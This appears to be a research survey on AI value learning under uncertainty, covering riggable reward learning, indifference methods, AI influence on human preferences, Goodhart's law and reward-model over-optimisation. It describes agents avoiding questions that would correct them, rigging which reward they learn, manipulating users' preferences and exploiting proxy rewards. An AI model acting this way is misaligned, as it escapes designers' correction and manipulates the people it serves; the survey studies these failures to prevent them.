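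The essay *Cake, or death!* begins with a naive agent that thinks "cake" and "death" are equally likely to be the right values, and judges its later acts by an even mix of the two. If it doesn't ask its programmer which is right, it will cause three deaths, which it values at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it will either bake one cake, which it now values at 0.5, or cause three deaths, which it now values at 1.5. The average is 1, so it doesn't ask. To fix this, the agent should judge each outcome by the values that are right in the world where it happens, as in the formula for value uncertainty. One cake then counts as 1 if the programmer has said "cake", and three deaths count as 3 if he has said "death", so asking is worth 2 on average, more than the 1.5 for not asking.

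In the sophisticated version, the repaired agent predicts that the programmer will say "cake". If it asks, it will make one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, its values stay divided and it causes three deaths, worth 1.5, so it avoids asking. If cakes had been easier to make than deaths, it would have been eager to ask, and would even have accepted some loss of value to do so.

Armstrong proposes a rule for values, "conservation of expected ethics", like the one the forecaster follows for rain. Whatever the agent does, the probability it expects to give each utility function afterwards must equal the probability it gives that function now. An agent that knows the programmer would say "cake" must then value cake already, whether or not it asks. A commenter on *Cake, or death!* suggested a similar fix, defining a world by everything that would happen under each of the agent's possible strategies.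 What the programmer would say is then a fact about the world even if nobody asks him.

The ultra-sophisticated version gets around this rule with a statement that mixes facts and values. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing but only one of the other, and will find out which is easy before it acts. It plans to make three of the easy thing, for an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. It then expects a reliable source to announce that the right thing is the hard one. After hearing this it could achieve only 1, so it would rather not listen, even though listening would leave its credence in cake at 50%, as the rule requires.

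Armstrong proposes applying the rule separately under every assumption about the facts. Under the assumption that death is easy, the agent must assign the same probability to cake being right whether or not it listens to the source. If it knows what the source will say, it must already be certain that cake is right if death is easy, so it gains nothing by not listening. Armstrong admits that he doesn't know how to build such an agent, and that the extended rule may be too strong to be useful.

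### A truthful adviser and a flatterer

A case with two advisers shows what the repairs have in common. An agent can do an easy task or a hard one, and each has a 0.5 probability of being the right one. Doing the right task is worth 10 if it is the easy one and 1 if it is the hard one. Doing the wrong task is worth 0. Without advice, the agent does the easy task, for an expected value of 5. A truthful adviser raises the expected value to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5.

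The other adviser says "easy" whatever the truth is. If the agent's designers let an adviser's answer determine which task is right, consulting him guarantees that the right task is the easy one, which is worth 10. The agent would give up to 4.5 to consult him instead of the truthful adviser. But if the answer is only evidence about which task is already right, his answer is useless, because he says "easy" either way. The agent would then do the easy task and expect 5, so it prefers the truthful adviser.

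Treating answers as evidence protects the agent only as far as it understands its advisers. If it mistakes a flatterer for an honest adviser, it will believe him and sometimes do the wrong task. Even then, it has no motive to seek out flatterers or to turn honest advisers into them.

### Riggable and influenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give this difference a formal definition. They treat a learning process as a rule that looks at a complete history, meaning everything the agent did and observed, and assigns a probability to each reward function. The process is uninfluenceable if those probabilities come only from what the history reveals about the environment:

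P(R | history) = Σ P(R | environment) × P(environment | history)

The agent's actions can help it find out which environment it is in, but they can't change which reward function belongs to that environment. A process is riggable if the agent's actions can change the average reward function it expects to end up with.

Their example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking is easier and brings a reward of 10, while medicine brings 1.

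- If the parents are sure to agree, but the child doesn't know on what, the process is uninfluenceable. Asking either parent reveals the same fact.
- If the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and the child knows this, the process is riggable. The child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask.
- If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable but influenceable. The chance of "banker" is 50% whomever the child asks. But when the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent still decides what counts as right.

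A riggable process can make an agent waste reward. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 he would get after asking the father. Yet asking the father would have scored one point more, whichever career is used to score both choices. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts a certain loss of reward in this way.

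Unriggable processes can still go badly wrong. For example, a coin toss might decide whether a machine plays white or black at chess, and the machine's goal might be for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can press a button that reverses the goal but not the side. White and black are each 50% likely to be the side it wants to win, whether or not it presses the button, so the process is unriggable. The machine presses the button because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. As with the mixed statement about cake, this leaves the overall probabilities the same but changes the connection between a fact and a value.

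The main theorem is that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart over a large enough set of possible environments. The two processes give the same average reward function after every history, so they lead to the same behaviour.

The counterpart may contain strange values. If B is the banker's reward function and D is the doctor's, the counterpart for the child with independent parents uses 1.5B − 0.5D when both parents would say "banker" and 0.5B + 0.5D when they would disagree. When the mother says "banker", these two cases are equally likely and average to B, as they should. But 1.5B − 0.5D counts a doctor's successes as failures, though neither parent sees them that way. The chess machine's counterpart also presses the button. So even an uninfluenceable process behaves sensibly only if its designers have tied values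 to the right facts.

Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple agents in a small grid. Money worth 10 to a banker lies just north of the start, and a stethoscope worth 1 to a doctor lies just south. The father is one step west, the mother is two steps east, and each step costs 0.1. The standard agent adopts the first answer it hears and stays undecided if it asks nobody. A "counterfactual" agent pursues whatever the mother would say if asked. The researchers treat her answer as correct, which gives these results:

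| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Its own estimate | Its true score | Score of the counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer, independently | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
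| The same answer, unknown which | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent knows what the mother will say but must walk over and hear her answer before it counts. In the second row, it avoids hearing an answer it could predict, like the agent that would not ask about cake. The experiment illustrates the definitions in an environment designed to fit them, and gives no estimate of how often larger systems would behave this way.

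### Finding a fact the agent cannot change

Uncertainty about values works like uncertainty about facts if the right values depend on something the agent cannot change. This condition holds by assumption in the off-switch game, because the person's goal is fixed before the robot moves.

Designers can try to tie the agent's reward function to a fact that the agent cannot influence. An agent told to maximise the reward function that somebody wrote and put in an envelope an hour ago cannot change that function. If the instruction refers to what the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write the message itself. Armstrong and colleagues suggest referring instead to what the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent could still write its own message, but it would learn nothing by doing so about the message that defines its reward. They prove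 that the same method makes any learning process uninfluenceable.

To make a learning process uninfluenceable, the designers have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. An uninfluenceable process also only prevents the agent from influencing what it learns. If the designers fix the goal as the number of smiles, the agent can't change that goal, but it could still drug people to make them smile.

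In the discussion of the essay *Proper value learning through indifference*, one commenter thought ordinary Bayesian reasoning was enough. The agent would need a model in which wanting something causes people to say so. If it had pressed someone for an answer, it would know that the pressure explained the answer and would learn nothing about what she wanted. The essay's author replied that this requires a definition of speech free from pressure and manipulation. Under a cruder rule that a thing is bad only if a person says so, the agent could prevent anything from being bad by killing everyone. The commenter answered that designers could describe one situation free from pressure without defining pressure in general.

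The commenter's argument works for an agent that already understands people well. Another participant explained why an early AI might need something simpler. Its designers could not yet define the intentions behind their corrections, but they could easily point it to a box in which they type those corrections, although the AI can affect what appears there.

### Making the agent indifferent

Designers could ensure that the agent gains nothing by interfering with the box, instead of putting it out of reach. The essay compares this to paying a donor to change charities. He gives £10 a day to a malaria charity and thinks a pound given to Oxfam does a tenth as much good. If someone offers to give the malaria charity £9 in return, he can send his £10 to Oxfam and lose nothing, since 9 + 0.1 × 10 = 10.

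Designers can pay an AI in utility. Suppose it is maximising u when an authorised signal tells it to maximise v instead. Armstrong would change its score to

v − E(v if it switches) + E(u if it does not switch)

plus any constants left over from earlier switches. The subtraction cancels what it expects to achieve by the new standard, and the addition restores what it expected by the old one. To give "if it does not switch" a definite meaning, the signal passes through a random device with a minute chance of blocking it permanently. He proves that the agent will maximise u until the switch and v afterwards, and that it gains nothing by causing or preventing the change.

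This removes the agent's incentive to consult the flatterer. Without advice, the agent expects a score of 5. If either adviser says "easy", its expected score becomes 10 − 10 + 5 = 5, and if the truthful adviser says "hard", it becomes 1 − 1 + 5 = 5. But this also removes the agent's incentive to consult the truthful adviser, whose advice would raise the expected result from 5 to 5.5. *Learning values versus indifference* says that, in general, an agent with ordinary uncertainty wants to learn its values but may also want to manipulate them, while an indifferent agent cares about neither.

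Armstrong suggests giving the agent a separate desire to learn, which would disturb its indifference by an amount designers could estimate. The agent would still have no reason to maintain the equipment that updates its values, and might take it apart for materials or build other agents without it. It would also sacrifice any amount of what it will value later for a slight gain in what it values now. For example, an agent that values baking bread now but will later value growing wheat would grind the last of the seed grain to bake one more loaf.

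Some commenters on *Proper value learning through indifference* feared that such an agent would let saboteurs change its values. The author answered that it would accept changes only by the authorised route and resist all others. Whoever controls that route would still control the agent's values. The agent also fails to meet Armstrong's conservation rule, because it keeps pursuing its old goal today even when it knows it will switch to a new one tomorrow.

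In return, designers don't need to understand the agent's goals. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe several methods of this kind and stress that they work even when nobody fully understands what a reward function implies. Some make an agent act as though a particular event could never happen, and others let its reward depend on an event without giving it a motive to change the event's probability. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) adds that designers can always create indifference, if necessary by deleting everything the agent values, though keeping the agent useful is the hard part.

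### People whose values change

What people want seems the obvious thing to tie an AI's values to, and the fact that it changes need not be a problem by itself. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), the person's preference can differ from one round to the next, but the whole sequence is fixed before the game begins. The assistant therefore has to keep up with the changes but cannot cause them.

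*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that restriction by letting each act change both the situation and the person's reward function. Its main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. At first he rates being shown one at −100. Seeing it makes him a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob gives in each round will convert him if it has at least three rounds, since −100 + 100 + 100 = 100.

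Even if the system knew exactly what Bob wants now and how each act would change what he wants, it would still be unclear which of his preferences, present or future, should be used to judge the result. Bayes' rule can't resolve this, because no fact is missing. The numbers aren't enough to resolve it either. Carroll and colleagues note that the influence can look desirable when the same figures come with a different story, as it might if the system were introducing Bob to opera.

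They compare eight answers to the question:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Favours making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Gives earlier objections no weight |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in early preferences |
| Natural shifts | The person's as it would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that course |
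| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, with no influence allowed | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's at each moment, one step ahead | Still favours quick influence, such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One reward function chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every reward function the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

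Optimizing initial reward can make a system hold people to their starting values, though it looks like the safest objective because the system cannot gain by changing a standard that is already fixed. If Bob started out as a believer, the system would keep him one, and would convert him back if he changed his mind. This objective can also drive people away from the values it serves. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life. A system optimizing for his first wish would push him into poetry and keep him there.

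Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD, which chooses the best policy among those that score at least as well as the system doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. For Bob, only doing nothing qualifies. They conclude that all eight objectives either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

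Natural shifts comes closest to the envelope, because the system can't change what Bob would have wanted if nobody had switched it on. The Bayesian treatment would therefore work. But what Bob would have wanted may be a poor guide. For example, a tutoring system designed this way would give no weight to a pupil's enjoyment of mathematics if she would never have come to enjoy it without the tutor.

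Some preferences may not exist until somebody asks about them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment in which rewording the question changed the preferences people stated. One wording was meant to bring answers closer to a particular mathematical model of preference. It did so only slightly, and significantly shifted them towards a rival model. The new wording may have changed how people understood the question rather than what they wanted. Either way, the designers' method of collecting the evidence affected it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a text on training models with human ratings, also observes that preferences "constantly drift" and depend on how choices are displayed.

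Recent work tends to treat AI systems' influence on people's preferences as something to regulate. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites Kanwal and Tran's argument that alignment should concern how AI systems affect the way people's preferences develop, and studies populations whose values drift. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a budget for this influence, under which designers would estimate how far a person's preferences under the system differ from what they would have been under some baseline, then cap both the total difference over a period and the shift at any one step.

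Such a cap would slow Bob's conversion without anyone having to decide which Bob is right. But it would also slow the pupil's progress, because it limits how far preferences move, whether or not the change makes the person better off. The result also depends on the baseline. For teaching, *Constructive Alignment* suggests using a human tutor as the baseline, and we would expect a tutor to change what a pupil wants.

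## Whether uncertainty about values prevents over-optimising a proxy

An agent that cannot influence its standard of success may still have a poor one. Uncertainty about values might limit the damage by keeping the agent from over-optimising any one standard. How much this helps depends partly on why the proxy would have failed.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant describe four ways in which optimising a proxy can make it an unreliable guide to the goal. *Regressional* failure comes from chance errors in the proxy, so it affects every inexact measure. Suppose an employer hires the applicant with the highest score on a test, where each score is the sum of skill and luck. The winner was probably lucky as well as skilled, so we should expect her to be less skilled than her score suggests. If skill and luck are independent and follow the same normal distribution, applicants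 who score 20 points above average are on average only 10 points above it in skill.

*Extremal* failure happens when optimisation reaches unusual cases where the connection between proxy and goal no longer holds. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives the example of a language model with three possible answers to a question. The proxy reward is 0.6 times an answer's true quality plus 0.4 times its superficial appeal, which is unrelated to quality.

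| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Superficial appeal | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The proxy looks reliable at first, because the better of the two common answers gets the higher reward. But a model trained hard to maximise it will give answer C, the worst of the three.

In *causal* failure, acting on the proxy changes how the proxy relates to the goal. For example, a planner might build windmills wherever a model predicts strong wind, until the windmills slow the wind and the predictions no longer hold. In *adversarial* failure, other people exploit the proxy for their own ends. According to a story that may not be true, British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it.

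A proxy does not always fail. Karwowski and colleagues optimised imperfect proxies in many small simulated environments with randomly generated rewards. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true reward rose at first and then fell as they optimised the proxy harder.

### Armstrong's argument and his model

Armstrong's case for keeping expected utility, which he made in 2018, has three premises and a conclusion:

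- A proxy does damage because it leaves out things that its designers know or suspect about what people value.
- The designers can put this knowledge into the agent's utility function, along with their uncertainty about what matters.
- An agent that maximises the expected value of this fuller function will give up some of what certainly matters to protect what might.
- Designers can therefore deal with Goodhart's law without giving up expected utility.

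The model in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* has 1,005 variables, all starting at 0. The agent knows that people care about five particular variables and about 100 of the other 1,000, but it doesn't know which 100. It has a budget of 1,000 to invest, and a variable that receives x reaches a value of √x, so each further unit of investment adds less. The figures below assume that 40 of the 1,000 unknown variables are "stiff", or hard to raise, and reach only √x/40.

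| What the agent maximises | Each known variable | Each ordinary unknown variable | Each stiff variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the 5 known variables | 14.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected mean of all 105 that matter | 8.3 | 0.83 | 0.0005 |
| Expected minimum of all 105 that matter | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

If the designers mention only the five known variables, the agent invests 200 in each and nothing in the 100 others that people care about, which is the usual Goodhart result.

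The expected mean does better. Each unknown variable has a 10% chance of mattering, so raising it by one unit is worth a tenth as much to the agent as raising a known variable by the same amount. With square-root returns, the best investment is proportional to the square of that worth. An ordinary unknown variable therefore gets a hundredth of the investment that a known one gets, while the stiff variables still get almost nothing.

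Armstrong thinks this neglect is dangerous because human values are fragile, meaning losing one important thing can ruin the rest. He therefore defines utility as the lowest value among the 105 variables that matter. The agent doesn't know which variables these are, but it can calculate the expected minimum for any plan.

About 40 stiff variables are enough to make the agent protect everything. The probability that people care about none of the 40 is roughly 0.9⁴⁰, or 0.015, so the odds are about 67 to 1 that at least one of them matters. A stiff variable needs 1,600 times the investment of an ordinary one to reach the same value, so raising all 40 a little further takes about 66 times as much investment as raising the other 965 by the same amount (64,000 against 965). The odds slightly exceed this investment ratio, so the agent brings every variable to the same level. With 20 stiff variables,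 the odds are only about 7 to 1 and the investment ratio is about 32 to 1, so the agent leaves the stiff ones at about 0.14 and raises the others to about 0.62.

(The essay says that a stiff variable needs 40 times the investment, but the agent would then protect stiff variables however few there were. The switch at about 40 that the essay reports requires the larger figure of 1,600. The essay also gives the expected mean as about 0.13, though its stated budget yields more than 1.)

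In the model, maximising expected utility can produce very cautious behaviour, but most of the caution comes from using the minimum. The agent was just as uncertain when it maximised the mean, and it still neglected the stiff variables. The cautious agent puts more than 98% of its budget into 40 variables that each have only a 10% chance of mattering. If the mean were the right standard, this plan would lower expected utility from about 1.15 to 0.12. Designers therefore need to know a good deal about the form of people's values, and to be honest about what they don't know.

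Armstrong mentions that the model also assumes that somebody has listed the 1,000 candidates and that people never want any of them to be lower. Commenters objected that the model omits extremal and causal failures, in which optimisation changes how the known variables relate to one another. Armstrong replied that designers who expect such changes can include them in the utility function, which would make the agent more cautious. He conceded that the model does not really deal with adversaries, or with values that change over time.

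### Demski's objections

Demski questioned the argument in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019). He starts from the view that a weighted average of slightly wrong utility functions is probably slightly wrong too. The average may be closer to the truth than any one function and withstand more optimisation before it fails, but he sees this as a difference of degree. The remaining gap may be very large. Marklund and colleagues prove, under their conditions, that a proxy must carry an astronomical number of bits of information about the true reward before a sufficiently capable agent can maximise it without catastrophe.

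Whether it is safe to maximise an average over possible standards can depend on the units used, as the language model's three answers show. Suppose an agent is 60% confident that quality is the right standard and 40% confident that superficial appeal is. Its expected utilities then equal the proxy rewards in the table, so it chooses the worst answer even though it considers the right standard more likely. If its designers first rescale both standards to run from 0 to 1, answer A scores 0.6 and answer C only 0.4, so the agent chooses A.

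Demski then considers the reply that maximising expected utility is the best anyone can do once they have quantified their uncertainty. He accepts this if the probability distribution is objectively correct, or if it captures someone's beliefs exactly. But a distribution engineers can build will at best be "good enough", and it is hard to say what that requires. Learning may not correct a flawed distribution, since Bayesian methods often need realisability to guarantee good results.

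For example, suppose a learner assumes that a coin lands heads either one third or two thirds of the time, when the coin is fair. Each head doubles the odds in favour of two thirds, and each tail halves them. Whenever heads are ten ahead, the learner is more than 99.9% confident in two thirds, and whenever tails are ten ahead, it is equally confident in one third. A fair coin will keep producing both situations, so the learner will swing between two false beliefs for ever.

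With values, the missing hypothesis may be one that includes something people care about. Neth describes a theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell which shows that if an agent has limited resources and maximises a proxy that increases with every feature it tracks, every feature the proxy leaves out falls to its lowest possible level. Averaging several proxies does not help if they all leave out beauty, for example, because the average leaves it out too. Neth similarly points out that a set of proxies can still miss something nobody is able to measure.

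Demski also distinguishes being Bayesian from being calibrated. Suppose an agent finds that plans it rated above 0.99 were worth only 0.5 on average. A calibrated learner would lower its future ratings of such plans, and might then prefer plans rated at 0.989. A Bayesian agent might never correct its ratings, because it only shifts credence between the hypotheses it started with, and "my highest ratings are too high" is hard to express as one of them. Demski thinks calibration does much to solve regressional failure. It doesn't solve extremal failure, because an agent has little or no experience of extreme cases to learn from.

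Even if the true utility function is among the candidates, the agent may sacrifice it completely if its weight is below ½. For example, suppose every function runs from 0 to 1, and the true function has a weight of 0.4 and the others a combined weight of 0.6. An outcome worth 0 by the true function and 1 by all the others has an expected utility of 0.6, while an outcome worth 1 by the true function and 0 by the others has only 0.4. If the true function's weight were 0.6 instead, any outcome worth 1 by it would have an expected utility of at least 0.6, and any outcome worth 0 by it would have at most 0.4, so the agent would never sacrifice it completely. The weights set the rate at which the agent trades one function against another, but they don't reserve a share of the resources for each.

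In the discussion, Demski gave the example of an AI with 50% credence that it should maximise paperclips and 50% that it should maximise staples. It has no reason to make half of each, since this scores no better on average than making only paperclips. It might look for an object that works as both, which he called a "stapleclip". If a stapleclip needs 1.5 times the metal of a paperclip, then metal for 900 paperclips makes 600 stapleclips. These are worth 600 by either standard, while 900 paperclips are worth 450 on average. But if a stapleclip needs three times the metal, the AI can make only 300, and it would do better to make only paperclips or only staples and risk being completely wrong.

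One commenter thought that candidate values would often overlap more than paperclips and staples do, especially where designers have mistaken part of what they want for the whole. An AI that treated endorphins, chemicals that the brain releases in pleasure, as the only human goal might fill the universe with drugged rats. If it gave half its credence to a fuller account of happiness, it might prefer happy people, who also have plenty of endorphins. The commenter admitted that the AI could still choose the rats if the endorphin standard was wrong enough.

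Another argued that an uncertain AI would ask people before doing anything that one of its plausible candidate value systems rated very badly. Demski answered that this may be true of moderately intelligent systems, but that asking has drawbacks and further questions will eventually stop distinguishing between the remaining candidates. These are likely to give similar ratings to familiar plans and different ratings to strange ones. Since there are far more strange plans than familiar ones, the plan with the highest average rating may well be a strange one that one candidate rates as terrible but the others rate highly enough to outweigh it.

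He also suspects that adversarial failure calls for some randomness in choice, such as quantilisers provide.

### Armstrong's replies

Armstrong agreed that his approach needs realisability, and proposed to guarantee it by definition. Designers would specify a process that constructs a utility function from evidence about a person, using normative assumptions to interpret the evidence. The right function is then whatever the process produces, so a large enough set of candidates is bound to contain it. He added that designers don't have to foresee every problem, as long as the process can identify problems when they come up.

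Defining the right function in this way guarantees that the learner can find it, but not that people would be happy with the result. If the normative assumptions are bad, the agent will confidently learn the wrong function. Demski preferred methods that don't assume realisability, partly because people may not have exact utility functions.

Armstrong replied that the threshold of ½ applies only if the true function is roughly linear in resources. Suppose two functions with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 compete for the same resources, and each is worth the square root of the share it gets. The best plan divides the resources in proportion to the squares of the weights, which gives the less likely function about 31% of the resources and 55% of its maximum value. Even a function with a weight of 0.1, competing against one with a weight of 0.9, would get about 11% of its maximum value. If both functions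 were linear, the less likely one would get nothing.

Later in 2019, Armstrong gave an example in which it is best to ignore one of two almost equally likely functions. A robot starts on the middle one of three squares. One function gives 1 point for each turn it spends on the left square, and the other gives 1 point for each turn on the right. The robot assigns the first function a probability of 50.1% and the second 49.9%, and it has no way to learn more, so it goes left and stays there.

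Someone who cares only about the right-hand function, and doesn't yet know which function will get the higher credence, should prefer a robot that will pick one side to one that will divide its time equally. She should prefer it even though picking a side looks like a Goodhart failure, since a difference of 0.2 percentage points leaves the right-hand function with no points. Over 100 turns, a robot that stays on one side collects 100 points on one function, while a robot that changes sides once collects 99 in total, because it spends a turn crossing the middle. Picking a side therefore gives her an even chance of 100 points, worth 50 on average, while dividing the time equally gives her 49.5.

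Armstrong concludes that people who fear such results are relying on further beliefs about their values. They may think returns diminish, in which case each further turn on the same side is worth slightly less and the robot keeps returning to both sides. They may also think serving one value can help or harm another. If a square gave 0.7 points a turn by the left-hand function and 0.5 by the right-hand one, the robot would expect about 0.60 there and choose it over the left square. But if a square gave 1.5 and −0.1, the robot would expect about 0.70 and go there, scoring lower on the right-hand function than if it had done nothing.

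The fear he considers hardest to remove is that a learner will give the right function too little credence or leave it out altogether. This may happen because proxies tend to be simpler than what people want, and learners tend to favour simple hypotheses. Demski's worry about realisability is similar.

By the end of their exchange, Armstrong and Demski both thought that more information about values and more honest uncertainty would reduce Goodhart effects, though Demski was unsure whether they could remove them completely. He also agreed that it would help to know when an agent can satisfy several candidate sets of values at once. Armstrong relies on diminishing returns for this, while Demski would rather rely on the shared evidence that all plausible candidates have had to fit.

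### Sensitivity to the prior

*AISC team report*, written at the 2023 AI Safety Camp, a research programme, works through simple cases of regressional failure, assuming that the proxy's errors average out to zero over all acts. An agent with correct beliefs about the errors can allow for lucky scores if it ranks acts by their expected true value, given their scores.

For example, suppose the true values of acts are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Act A scores 3 on a measure with error variance 0.25, and act B scores 4 on a measure with error variance 3. The agent divides each score by 1 plus the error variance to get the act's expected true value, which is 3 / 1.25 = 2.4 for A and 4 / 4 = 1 for B. The agent therefore chooses A, although B has the higher score.

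Now suppose the agent wrongly believes that the second measure is as accurate as the first. It calculates that B is worth 4 / 1.25 = 3.2 and chooses it, but B is really worth 1 on average. The problem returns even though the agent used the correct rule, because it was wrong about the size of the errors.

The team's own examples had more complicated errors. When the size of the error varied from act to act, acts with moderate scores had the highest expected true value. At very high scores, the expected true value fell back towards the average for all acts, because a very high score mainly indicated a large error. When errors clustered around three different values, the expected true value rose and fell several times as the score increased.

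In another simulation, the proxy closely tracked the true value of "safe" acts but revealed little about "unsafe" ones. An agent with ideal beliefs could tell the two kinds apart and avoid the unsafe acts, but an agent with only an estimate of those beliefs could still suffer from Goodhart's law.

They describe this as a second level of Goodhart's law, because the agent's estimate of expected utility is now a proxy for the expected utility it would calculate with ideal beliefs. Adding beliefs about the errors in its beliefs would only create a third level. The team still hopes that the first level of Bayesian reasoning reduces the problem. Their simulations are toy examples that show how a wrong prior can do damage, but not how wrong the priors of real systems are likely to be.

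### Experiments with uncertain rewards

Tests on language models need a measure of the true reward. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and compared the proxy's scores with the gold model's. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises their finding that the gold reward rose and then declined as training moved the language model away from its original behaviour.

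The true reward may also not rise at all. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers trained a model for legal reasoning with a proxy that rewarded superficial features of its answers. The proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed around zero. Over the second half of training, the proxy averaged 1.02 and the true reward averaged 0.03.

Researchers can estimate how uncertain a reward is by training several reward models and comparing their scores. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and the models gave widely varying scores to a single answer about who created Superman. The paper proposes a training method that uses this variation to let a language model move further from its original behaviour where the reward is more certain.

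Banerjee and colleagues first simulated a choice among three options, in which the worst option had the least reliable estimate. They drew 1,000 sets of estimates and compared the results with choosing at random. Ordinary optimisation had a 39% chance of doing worse than random choice, compared with 0.15% for the method that used the uncertainty. The second figure is imprecise with 1,000 draws, but the difference is very large. In further simulations, the method made results steadier mainly when some rewards were much more uncertain than others, which is when it should help most.

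They then trained three small or medium-sized language models, making 80 copies with each method for every pairing of language model and reward source. The copies trained with the new method had more consistent true rewards, though consistent rewards are not necessarily high. For two of the three models, the researchers had larger language models give a range of scores for each text and defined the true reward as the midpoint of that range, so the errors averaged zero by design. The paper's proofs also assume that errors are independent and average zero. The results are good evidence that uncertainty helps against regressional failure, but the experiments did not test a proxy that is wrong in the same direction everywhere.

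Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, explain why having several reward models is not enough to make a system cautious. Suppose ten models all give one answer a score of 5. Eight of them give another answer 8, but the other two give it −4. The second answer has the higher average, 5.6, so a system that maximises the average will choose it despite the two warnings. To penalise disagreement, the paper replaces the average with

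effective reward = −β × log(average of e^(−r/β))

where r is each model's score and a smaller β means more caution. With β at 4, the first answer still gets 5, but the second gets only about 1.7.

Hahami and colleagues derive this formula from a worst-case rule, but an expected-utility maximiser would rank two answers in the same order as the formula does if its utility for a score of r were −e^(−r/β). Each extra point then adds less utility than the one before, and low scores have very low utility. As in Armstrong's model, the caution comes from the shape of the utility function.

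The formula can only penalise errors on which the models' scores differ. According to Hahami and colleagues, earlier experiments with groups of reward models found that pessimistic rules reduced over-optimisation, but that the models in a group can fail in the same way. If the people who rated the training answers preferred long ones, all ten models could learn to reward length. They would then give a long, bad answer similarly high scores, which the formula would barely lower.

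## Decision rules proposed in place of expected utility

An agent that is uncertain about values still takes a weighted average over the candidate values for each act and chooses the act with the highest average. Several proposals change how the agent chooses, mostly because their supporters doubt that designers can get the candidates and their weights right.

| Rule | How the agent chooses | What it drops | Where it still uses probabilities |
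|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case over utility functions | Takes the act whose lowest expected utility, by any candidate function, is highest | Credences in the candidates | Predicting what each act will lead to |
| Worst case over sets of probabilities | Takes the act whose lowest expected utility, by any probability in a set, is highest | A single probability for each event | Describing the set |
| Quantiliser | Picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of ordinary acts | Always taking the top act | Scoring acts and describing ordinary behaviour |
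| Incomplete preferences | Never takes an option it ranks below another, and picks at random among the rest | A ranking of every pair of options | Comparing the options it does rank |

Only the second rule changes how the agent represents its beliefs about the world, and it replaces one probability with many.

### The worst case over utility functions

A worst-case agent has a list of candidate utility functions but no credences in them. It chooses the act that maximises

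the minimum over j of Σᵢ P(wᵢ | act) × Uⱼ(wᵢ)

Choosing by the worst case can protect values that averaging would sacrifice. The AI that was split evenly between paperclips and staples had no reason to make half of each when it averaged. If it has enough metal for 900 of either, making only paperclips yields 0 in the worst case, while making 450 of each yields 450, so an AI that chooses by the worst case divides the metal.

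The rule still depends on the units of the candidate functions. The language model's three answers had qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and their superficial appeal was 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. If quality and appeal are the two candidate functions, the answers' lower scores are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, so a worst-case agent gives the third answer, which has the lowest quality. If designers first rescale both functions to run from 0 to 1, the lower scores become 0, 0.125 and 0, and the agent gives the second answer. Averaging the rescaled functions favoured the first.

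The rule also gives every function on the list a veto, however absurd the function is. If the designers add a third candidate that values only drawing pins, the AI will use a third of its metal to make them. With credences, the AI could treat that candidate as a remote possibility, but the rule discards credences.

### Armstrong's argument for a mixture

In 2021, Armstrong made a general case against such rules, which take the minimum across the candidate utility functions instead of the average, in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*. His earlier model also used a minimum, but within each utility function, and the agent still averaged over the candidates.

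He argues that anyone who prefers a worst-case rule needs a reason to expect it to do better. If the reason is good, designers can build it into the utility functions or their credences. The agent then benefits from the reason and can also weigh it against other things, which a worst-case rule does not allow.

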